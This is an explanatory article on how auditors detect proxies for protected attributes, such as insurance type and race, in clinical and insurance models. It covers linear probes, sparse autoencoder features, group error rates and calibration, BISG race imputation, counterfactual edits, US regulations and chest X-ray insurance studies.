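# Finding proxies for protected attributes inside predictive models with sparse autoencoder features

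## Proxies, protected attributes and dictionary features

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that law or policy bars from influencing a decision. A proxy is information that can stand in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Predictive models in medicine, lending and insurance can depend on proxies even when their developers withhold the attribute. An auditor can look for this dependence by comparing predictions across groups or by examining the numbers a model computes on the way to a prediction. A recent tool for the second method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks those numbers into parts a person can often name.

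### Reconstructing a missing column

An American hospital might use a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The model's inputs are each patient's postcode, record of earlier visits and clinical notes, but not their insurance type. Most patients have Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 or with certain disabilities; Medicaid, the public programme for families on very low incomes; or private insurance. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses insurance type as a proxy for socioeconomic position, and Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, list it among the sensitive attributes that raise the same concerns as race.

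The missing information would improve the model's predictions. In the records used in *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024), the readmission rate was 20.3% for patients with government insurance, 11.2% for the privately insured and 6.3% for those who paid for themselves. A model that separates these groups makes smaller errors, so training favours separating them.

Each input carries part of the information a model needs to infer a protected attribute, and postcode is the familiar example. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital that predicts which inpatients could leave soonest, so that case managers can prevent delays in their discharge. If living in a poor or predominantly African American neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, the help goes to patients from richer, whiter neighbourhoods.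 According to a digest by The Living Library, co-author Marshall Chin had worked on a real project that ran into this problem.

Visit history is also correlated with insurance status, since patients who have missed appointments before tend to be uninsured, as *Preventing patient absenteeism* reports from earlier studies. The wording of notes is correlated with it too. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for unfavourable uses of terms such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". After adjustment for race, age, illness and other factors, the odds of such a description were 2.66 times as high for patients on Medicaid as for privately insured patients, and 2.08 times as high for patients on Medicare. Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient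 Descriptors*, found lower odds for commercially insured women in notes from two maternity hospitals in Washington. Medicare is even easier to infer if the model also sees age. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), 81% of the radiographs of Medicare patients came from people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance.

None of these cues identifies a patient's insurer, and only 8.2% of the Chicago patients had even one negative descriptor in their notes, but weak cues can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in five is on Medicaid (odds of 1 to 4). Suppose also that Medicaid patients are three times as likely as other patients to live in a certain postcode, two and a half times as likely to have a run of missed appointments, and twice as likely to have a negative descriptor. If the cues are independent within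 each group, a patient who shows all three has odds of ¼ × 3 × 2.5 × 2 = 3.75 to 1 of being on Medicaid, a probability of 79%. Real cues overlap (a poor neighbourhood may also have poor transport), so the true figure would be lower. The model doesn't calculate these odds explicitly. Training adjusts its weights and keeps a combination of inputs that tracks insurance because it lowers the error.

Deleting the insurance column therefore removes only one copy of the information. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco encountered this problem in a model that predicts missed appointments. The model is built into the electronic record system Epic, and clinics can use its predictions to double-book slots. Its inputs included ethnicity, body mass index and "financial class", a billing category that normally records who pays. According to *Study: AI tools built into EHRs present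 potential biases*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the team rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics and concluded that the inequity would persist, because a history of missed appointments can itself reflect a job that allows no time off.

Redacting text has the same problem. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes at two hospitals. Their models could still tell Black patients from White ones, although 42 physicians shown the redacted notes could not. On one hospital's notes, the models stayed well above chance even after the researchers removed the strongest remaining predictors. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Deleting the attribute also makes auditing harder. Blier-Wong (2026) points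 out in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that without a record of the attribute, researchers cannot directly measure how accurately the other data recover it.

### Readable, relied on, wrong

Three separate questions need different evidence: whether a model could reconstruct a patient's insurance, whether its predictions depend on it, and whether such dependence would be objectionable.

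An attribute is *readable* if a classifier can recover it from the model's activations, the internal numbers described below. Readability is not a fault in itself. Adam and colleagues note that Black patients have higher rates of diabetes and asthma, so their clinical notes mention these conditions more often, and an algorithm will learn this pattern.

*Reliance* means that the model's prediction changes when someone changes or removes information about the attribute. A model can contain readable information that its later stages do not use. Blier-Wong notes that being able to predict an attribute from an insurance pricing model's inputs does not establish that the attribute affects anyone's premium. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) measures how strongly chest X-ray models encode sex, age and race, separately measures their gaps in diagnostic performance, and tests whether the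 two are related.

Whether reliance on a protected attribute or its proxy is wrong depends on medicine, law and the purpose of the prediction, and measurements inside the model cannot settle it. Leaving race out of a model can harm the people the omission is meant to protect. In a cohort of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* estimates that a model without race would understate the risk of a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. The American Heart Association still left race out of its PREVENT risk equations, out of concern that readers might take its inclusion to imply a genetic cause.

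In another case, race turned out to be unnecessary for predicting the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. An older calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower likelihood of success. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed just as well, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that including race may lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for certain groups, and suggests that race may be better kept for auditing.

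Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, accordingly target only reliance on race where race is irrelevant to the task. They do not require equal rates of positive predictions across groups, because a model forced to meet that standard might ignore clinical facts that correlate with race. Whether relying on a proxy is fair also depends on how the prediction is used. The San Francisco team kept a predictor of missed appointments but let clinics respond to it only in ways that helped the patient. Its dependence on past absences had looked unfair when the predictions were a reason to double-book, but was much easier to defend when they were a reason to help. Twelve clinics adopted the predictor, and their no-show rates fell by an average of 9% from the year before.

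### Layers, activation vectors and probes

A neural network turns an input into a prediction in stages called layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list on. A layer's output for one input is an activation vector, and each position in it is a neuron. Researchers call the vector an embedding when another model takes it as input.

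A language model computes one such vector for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, so an auditor must choose which to examine. Liu and colleagues compared the vector at the last token of a hospital record with the average over all its tokens. After they trained a summarising model so that classifiers could hardly recover race from the last-token vector, classifiers could still recover it substantially better from the average. A finding that an attribute can or cannot be read from one vector may therefore not hold for another.

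The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that an auditor trains on activation vectors while leaving the model itself untouched. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

where $w$ holds one weight per neuron, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The auditor fits $w$ and $c$ on patients whose insurance status is on record, then checks the probe on patients it has not seen. Because the probe can only add up weighted neurons, it detects an attribute that lies along some direction in the space of activations and can miss one that the model stores in a more tangled form. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), linear probes failed to recover race from some X-ray models while a small neural network succeeded. A failed probe does not establish that the information is absent.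 It may also become usable only in combination: Blier-Wong recommends predicting the attribute from the embedding alone, from the model's ordinary variables alone, and from both together, since a patient's location might help to interpret a pattern in the text.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which medical papers also call the c-statistic. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. For example, if a probe for Medicaid coverage gives two Medicaid patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two privately insured patients 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a Medicaid patient with a privately insured one. The probe ranks three of these pairs correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

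The same score can be computed for any classifier. The best models of Adam and colleagues reached 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other, meaning they ranked about four pairs in five correctly. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.70 and 0.68 on two collections of images. Scores like these are too low to identify a patient's insurance type with confidence, but a signal of that strength can still shift predictions across thousands of patients.

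### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A probe shows that an attribute is readable, but not what the model associates it with. On the standard account, which some researchers now dispute, inspecting neurons one at a time doesn't show this either, because single neurons mix concepts. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes this phenomenon, known as superposition, in which a concept such as "heart failure" is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and concepts can share neurons with little confusion because most of them are absent from most inputs.

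A dictionary is meant to undo the sharing. It offers many more directions than there are neurons and describes each activation vector with only a few of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary from a large collection of activation vectors. Its first part, the encoder, turns a vector $h$ of length $d$ into a longer list $z$ of length $m$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + a)$$

Here $W$ and $a$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one dictionary feature. A sparsity rule then keeps most entries at zero. Under a top-k rule, the network retains the $k$ largest entries and discards the rest. Under an L1 penalty, it pays a price in training for the sum of all the entries. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector:

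$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over the collection:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accurate reconstruction. A top-k autoencoder can omit this penalty. Designers commonly fix the directions at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The L1 penalty also makes the surviving strengths too small, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. The JumpReLU design avoids relying on the L1 penalty by learning a threshold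 that a feature must pass to count as active.

A toy case shows the trade. Let a layer have three neurons, and let its activation vector for one patient be (1.2, 2.3, 0.8). The dictionary holds five directions: the three neurons themselves, a direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) that is active for missed appointments, and a direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) that is active for public insurance. Set $b$ to zero and $\lambda$ to 0.1. With a strength of 2 on missed appointments and 1 on public insurance, the decoder produces

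$$2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)$$

The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, for a loss of 0.31. Describing the patient neuron by neuron would leave no error, but the penalty would be 0.1 × 4.3 = 0.43, so the two-feature description has the lower loss. It also shows the problem with reading the second neuron directly. Missed appointments contribute 1.6 to that neuron's value of 2.3 and public insurance contributes 0.6, but the two contributions can't be told apart from the value alone.

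Researchers name the features after training, by looking at the inputs on which each one is most active. Ahsan and Wallace took ready-made dictionaries of about 16,000 features for two of Google's Gemma 2 language models and ran hospital discharge summaries through them. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but a single feature, active on references to African American identity, separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature also responded to cocaine use and incarceration, an association that a probe's score alone would not have revealed. But Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a model may not use a feature that predicts an attribute well, and researchers still disagree about how often dictionaries recover a model's real features.

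To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature and see how the output changes. Ablation sets the feature to zero or removes its contribution. In the toy case, ablating the public-insurance feature subtracts (0, 0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.2, 1.7, 0) for the next layer. Steering raises or lowers the feature instead. A circuit is the set of internal components and connections that carries information from input to output for one behaviour. For example, a circuit could run from a record of missed appointments, through a public-insurance feature, to a higher readmission score.

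## What a fairness audit can establish without opening the model

An auditor doesn't need to see a model's activations to find out which patients it fails. Auditors usually count the model's mistakes in each group first, then check whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group, and then edit individual records to see whether the output changes. The first two checks require a record of each patient's group, or an estimate of it.

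### Error rates by group

*Demographic parity* holds when a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group. American employment regulators use a loose version, the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority group's rate, that counts as initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the criterion relates to the job (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*).

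In medicine, parity can be the wrong target because groups can differ in how often they are ill. Suppose 10% of patients in one group have a disease and 20% in another. A model that makes no mistakes would flag patients at those rates and so fail parity. To pass, it would have to miss sick people in the second group or flag healthy people in the first. Ahsan and Wallace rejected parity on similar grounds.

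*Equal error rates* is a standard that compares predictions with what actually happened. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, write it as

$$\Pr[h(x) \neq y \mid z_1 = 1] \approx \Pr[h(x) \neq y \mid z_2 = 1]$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's yes-or-no prediction for a patient with record $x$, $y$ is the true outcome, and $z_k = 1$ for members of group $k$. This total mixes two mistakes with different costs. Medical auditors therefore usually report them separately: the false negative rate is the share of sick patients the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, is one minus the false negative rate.

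An auditor might test a model on two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 sick in each. If the model misses 20 sick patients in group A and 35 in group B, its sensitivity is 80% for group A and 65% for group B. If it were equally likely to miss a sick patient in either group, a gap at least this wide would appear in only about 2 of 100 samples of this size. The auditor therefore has good evidence that the model misses sick patients more often in group B, although the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points).

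The counts do not identify the cause. Patients in group B may have earlier-stage disease, or the training data may have included few of them. The model may have inferred group membership and lowered their scores because of it. The recorded diagnoses, which the auditor has to treat as correct, may also be less reliable in one group.

False alarms narrow the possibilities. The table gives group A's results and two invented versions of group B's, both with 35 missed patients.

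| | Sick patients missed (of 100) | Healthy patients flagged (of 900) | All patients flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 90 | 170 | 110 |
| Group B, scores too low | 35 | 37 | 102 | 72 |
| Group B, poor ranking | 35 | 105 | 170 | 140 |

If group B's scores are only shifted lower, the model misses more of group B's sick patients but wrongly flags fewer healthy ones. With bell-shaped score distributions, these figures fit a model that ranks patients equally well in both groups, and a lower threshold for group B would match group A's results. The total error rate is misleading here because it is lower in group B. If the model instead ranks group B's patients poorly, it misses more sick patients and wrongly flags more healthy ones than in group A, and moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The model flags 170 patients in each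 group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly.

### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated if, among patients the model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the disease. The auditor sorts each group's patients into bands by score and compares the predicted risk with the observed rate in each band. If 30 in 100 of group B's patients in the 20% band are sick, the score understates their risk, and using the same threshold for every group will put them at a disadvantage.

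A well-calibrated model can still have different error rates in different groups. Suppose a model gives each patient either a 10% or a 60% risk of disease, these scores are accurate in both groups, and the model flags everyone who scores 60%. In one group of 1,000, 100 patients score high. Of the group's 150 sick patients, 60 score high and 90 score low, so the model misses 60% of them. In a second group of 1,000, 400 patients score high, and the model misses only 60 of the 300 sick patients, or 20%. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated in both groups and also have equal false negative and false positive rates. An auditor therefore has to decide which standard matters for the decision at hand.

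### Gaps that arise at a shared threshold

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested whether real gaps come from poor ranking or from the threshold. The researchers used 702,206 images from ten datasets and 13 public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into an embedding. They left the encoders unchanged and built 133 linear disease classifiers on top of them. They set each classifier's threshold at the score that 80% of images with the disease reached in a validation set, and used that threshold for every group.

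At the two hospitals that had recorded race, none of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers showed a statistically significant race difference in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with disease above those without. False positive rates, however, differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

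Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease, as expected if their scores run lower. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical classifier wrongly flagged 13% of disease-free images from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. It caught 50% of real findings in the Hispanic group and 70% in the White group.

Sex differences followed the same pattern, apart from eight classifiers at one hospital, seven of them for enlarged hearts. Age was an exception, because the ranking itself differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers. The ranking also differed significantly by insurance status in 59 classifiers, but in none once the researchers compared patients within the same age band. An auditor who skipped that step could have blamed insurance for a difference that largely reflects the age of Medicare patients.

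The choice of encoder hardly affected the race gap in false positives. The researchers also trained 22 encoders, some on race-balanced data and some on radiology reports without demographic terms, and the median gap stayed at 9 to 10 per 100. It was also about 9 per 100 with a randomly weighted encoder, which had learned nothing from any image. An auditor who finds such a gap therefore cannot assume that training gave the encoder a harmful race feature, and should look at the threshold before searching the activations for one. The classifiers may still use race, because even random weights pass on differences between images, and a classifier trained on top of them can exploit those differences.

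At the first hospital, the test could typically detect only AUC differences above about 0.08, so smaller differences in ranking may exist. The researchers also did not test separate thresholds for each racial group, which would require a hospital to consult a patient's race whenever it used the model.

The study also showed two ways an audit can go wrong. Pooling the hospitals made 40 of the 117 classifiers appear to rank patients more accurately in some races than in others, because the hospitals had different racial mixes. When the researchers shuffled race labels at random among patients, so that no real gap remained, a test that treated every image as independent still gave a significant false-positive gap 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients, with all of their images, reduced this to 5%.

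### When nobody recorded race

All of these comparisons need to know each person's group, and many lenders and insurers do not collect race. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, it estimates the probability of belonging to group $r$ from the relation

$$P(r \mid s, g) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)$$

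Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The method computes this product for every group, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two groups, 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and an area is home to 0.1% of all White residents and 0.4% of all Black residents. The estimated probability that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 0.4 × 0.004 / (0.4 × 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.001), or about 73%. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. Both assume that name and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

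Auditors often assign each person to the most probable group and then run a regression, which estimates the difference in price or approval between groups after adjusting for permitted factors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, worked out what the labelling errors do to the result. In the simplest regression, the average that an auditor should expect for people labelled $j$ is

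$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{\beta}_j] = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_j}\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k$$

where $\beta_k$ is the true average for group $k$, $n_{k \to j}$ is the number of people from group $k$ whom the method labels $j$, and $\tilde{n}_j$ is the total number labelled $j$. Each estimate is thus a mixture of several groups' averages, and mixing tends to pull them together.

Xin and colleagues linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to average car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and gender. By stated race, the premium for Black voters was $2.66 a month higher than for White voters. BIFSG labelled 82,036 White voters as Black and 140,072 Black voters as White, and this mixing by itself would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. But when they regressed the actual premiums on the BIFSG labels, the gap was $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the labels understated the gap,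 at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

The figure is inflated because the method tends to assign people to the most common group in their neighbourhood, and premiums also depend on neighbourhood, so its errors are correlated with premiums. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap between Black and White voters was still larger by label ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). This dataset may exaggerate the inflation, since its premiums vary only with area, age and gender, not with each driver's own record. Even so, the labels could determine whether an insurer passes an audit.

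A proxy that guesses race more accurately does not necessarily produce a better audit. Diana and colleagues cite earlier research in which proxies trained to minimize classification errors still produced substantially biased audits. They propose training the proxy so that its average prediction matches a group's share of all patients and its share of the patients the model gets wrong. An auditor needs these two shares to measure the group's error rate, so the proxy gives the correct rate even if it often misjudges individuals. Training it still requires some data that records people's true group.

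### Changing one detail and comparing outputs

In counterfactual substitution, an auditor copies a record, changes only the stated race, sex or name, and compares the model's two outputs. A consistent difference is direct evidence that the model relies on the edited words. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor can repeat unchanged prompts to measure how much of a difference is noise.

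Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, applied the method to ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The audit used 98 sentences from real notes, such as one about a patient who became [hidden word] when staff tried to reposition them. Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and gender into each sentence and compared the probability of a target word with its probability for a White man. For behavioural and evaluative words, the score was

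$$\log P(w \mid S, D) - \log P(w \mid S, D_0)$$

where $w$ is the target word, $S$ the sentence, $D$ the inserted description and $D_0$ "White Male".

"Agitated" became less likely for Black patients and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" all became less likely for Black patients. Yet Black patients' notes contained "requested" and "declined" more often than White patients' notes did. Soetan concludes that the model mostly generates such associations itself rather than inheriting them from its training data.

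The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the word shifts. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings contradict the notes, but the paper's tables list only 17 significant findings in total. The word frequencies also seem to come from very little text, since every figure for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as expected in a sample of about 2,100 words. A shift in the probability of "agitated" also does not show that a readmission or diagnosis model built on ClinicalBERT would treat any patient differently.

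The result of a hiring audit can depend heavily on what the auditor changes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five older language models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Male versions received higher average estimates than female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

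Besides the different names, the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female versions "empathetic" and "people manager". The researchers therefore varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately from the descriptive wording in 300 résumés, and tested four of the models. In the recruiter role, a male name line raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three models. In GPT-4o-mini it had no significant effect, but the male-coded wording raised the estimate by about 1%. An auditor who swapped only names and pronouns would have passed that model. The wording had a significant effect in all eight combinations of model and role. An employer might defend part of this effect, because "technical lead" can describe a real difference in experience.

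A substitution can also fail because the model doesn't detect the intended attribute. When Keita and colleagues asked four models which group a résumé was meant to represent, the models answered correctly almost every time for the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions, but only 8% of the time for the White versions.

The surrounding text also affects the results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small models candidate profiles that differed only in an explicit gender or race label. Competitive wording in the job advertisement lowered women's scores, and cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty. Keita and colleagues cite other research in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the hiring prompts became realistic.

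Proxies spread over many inputs are harder to detect. The readmission model described earlier has no insurance field to edit. The invented patient with missed appointments, a negative description and a postcode more common among Medicaid patients had a 79% probability of being on Medicaid. If the auditor substitutes a postcode that is equally common among Medicaid and other patients, the odds fall from 3.75:1 to 1.25:1, but the probability is still 56%, far above the 20% for patients in general. The readmission score might hardly change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that insurance status does not affect the model's predictions.

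To edit all the cues to a patient's insurance together, an auditor has to know what they are. Editing them also changes facts that may matter medically, such as missed appointments, so a change in the score can't be attributed to insurance alone. An X-ray has no words to edit. Auditors can instead compare the scores of real patients from different groups who match on their clinical state, but this doesn't show where in the model the information is represented.

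### What American rules require

The main federal regulation for clinical models is *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, part of a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (Federal Register, 2024). It forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". According to DLA Piper (2024), the term covers non-automated tools as well as AI, and accepting Medicare payments is enough to make a provider subject to the rule. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* states that the rule also covers health insurers. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives the effective date as 1 May 2025.

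Organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" a listed attribute, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool. The copy of the rule at CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in February 2026, still had this wording. The rule does not prescribe a statistical test, and insurance status is not a listed attribute. On a literal reading, the duty to identify tools does not cover a model that reconstructs race from postcodes and notes, because no single input measures race. The general prohibition on discrimination still applies to the use of such a model.

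Evidence of unequal outcomes may now carry less legal weight. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects regardless of intent, to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Section 1557's ban on race discrimination is based on Title VI, so the change could weaken a complaint that relies only on a gap such as 20 missed patients against 35.

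Insurance regulators have gone further towards requiring statistical tests, as Xin and colleagues describe. In a 2023 model bulletin, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners emphasises testing AI systems for unfair discrimination. New York's Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, encourages insurers to measure unequal effects in underwriting and pricing. Under the letter, insurers are not expected to collect more data on protected attributes, and they may use group membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

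A 2021 Colorado law makes insurers responsible for testing their data and models. The state's 2023 draft rule would require life insurers to regress underwriting decisions and premiums each year on race inferred with BIFSG, adjusting for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap were statistically significant and above a set size, the insurer would have to find out which of its external data inputs contributed to it.

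## Measuring whether the attribute can be read from the data or the model

To find which inputs contributed to a gap, an auditor can first test which of them carry information about the protected attribute. The auditor can train a classifier to predict the attribute from raw inputs, such as X-ray images, to measure how much of this information the data contain, or train a probe on a finished model's activation vectors to measure how much someone could recover from that model. For race in chest X-rays, the two results can differ widely.

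### Training the classifier and checking its score

The auditor divides the patients into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. All of one patient's images must stay in the same set. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 3.8 images per patient in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and 3.0 in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. If a patient's images were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could recognise the patient's ribcage and repeat the insurance label it had learned for that person. It would score well without having learned anything that applies to new patients.

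To check the procedure, the auditor assigns the insurance labels at random and trains again. The labels now have no relation to the images, so the AUC should fall to about 0.5. A clearly higher score means that information is leaking from the training set into the test set. All of a patient's images should get the same random label, which is how *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) shuffled race. If each image gets its own random label, recognising a patient doesn't help predict the label, so the check misses the leak that occurs when one patient's images are in both sets.

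The images might reveal nothing beyond age, sex and race, so the auditor also trains a classifier on those three alone and compares the scores. The auditor can also train and test within one subgroup, such as White patients, so that differences in race can't explain any remaining signal.

The mix of patients can change a score drastically. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish White patients from others in heart ultrasound videos. With equal shares of men and women in both groups, the AUC was 0.57. They then gradually increased the imbalance until every White patient was male and every other patient was female. The AUC rose towards 0.84, the score for predicting sex itself. The increase came from the network detecting sex, not from race becoming easier to detect.

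### Insurance type in normal chest X-rays

Age is the main confounder to rule out when predicting insurance, because most Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to identify Medicaid patients from MIMIC-CXR images of patients of all ages, and it reached an AUC of 0.70. Ranking patients by age alone also gave 0.70. A network predicted from the images whether a patient was 60 or older with an AUC of 0.90, so age could explain the entire insurance result.

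Chen and colleagues therefore used only images of patients under 65. They also kept only frontal images labelled as having no finding and no tubes or other devices, because rates of chest disease may differ by insurance type. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. They merged Medicaid and Medicare into one "public" group and kept all of a patient's images in the same set. They then trained three kinds of network to distinguish public from private insurance.

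The best network produced the AUCs of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert mentioned earlier. The weakest scored 0.62 and 0.61. With random labels on the MIMIC-CXR images, the best network's AUC fell to 0.51. Five simpler classifiers that saw only age, race and sex scored no higher than 0.59.

The networks could still plausibly have used race to predict insurance type, since 43.5% of White patients' training images in MIMIC-CXR came from people with private insurance, compared with 27.1% of Black patients' images. But when Chen and colleagues used only White patients, the best network still scored 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.65 on CheXpert, where it had only about 2,500 training images.

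These controls make race an unlikely source of most of the signal, but they do less to rule out age. Chen and colleagues sorted ages into three bands, the last running from 50 to 64, and none of the runs held age constant. If the simpler classifiers saw only the band, a model that could read age more precisely from the image could still beat them. Body weight may also contribute, since Jabbour and colleagues could detect obesity in X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 and Chen and colleagues didn't control for it. The merged label also includes Medicare patients. People under 65 qualify for Medicare mainly through disability, so part of the signal may reflect long-term illness instead of low income.

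To find where the signal lies, Chen and colleagues divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a 3 × 3 grid and retrained one of the networks with different squares blacked out. Its AUC was 0.67 on whole images and between 0.65 and 0.67 with any one square blacked out. When only one square was visible, the AUC ranged from 0.59 (bottom right) to 0.64 (top left). The signal is therefore spread across the image, with somewhat more of it in the upper two-thirds, and an auditor couldn't remove it by masking a marker in one corner.

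### Physiology, equipment or care pathway

The networks may be detecting traces of poverty in the body, differences between machines, or differences in how patients come to be X-rayed. Chen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, suggesting that stress, poor nutrition and limited access to care might alter bone density, soft tissue or blood vessels. They argue that differences between hospitals can't fully explain the results, because the strongest ones came from MIMIC-CXR, which covers a single hospital.

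This is weak evidence for physiology. MIMIC-CXR also supplied nearly six times as many images, which Chen and colleagues suggest is the main reason for its higher score. And a single hospital can have many machines and image patients in different ways. Patients who can walk to the radiology department usually stand for the X-ray, and the beam passes from back to front. For patients who are too ill to move, staff bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam passes from front to back. Portable images make up 60.5% of the MIMIC-CXR frontal images analysed in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues pooled both views. If publicly insured patients are more often X-rayed in bed, a network could predict insurance partly from the direction of the beam.

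The patch tests are inconclusive because bone density, body fat, exposure settings and beam direction can all affect the whole image. A better test would train and score the classifier separately within each view, machine and department. It would also measure how well those three variables alone predict insurance.

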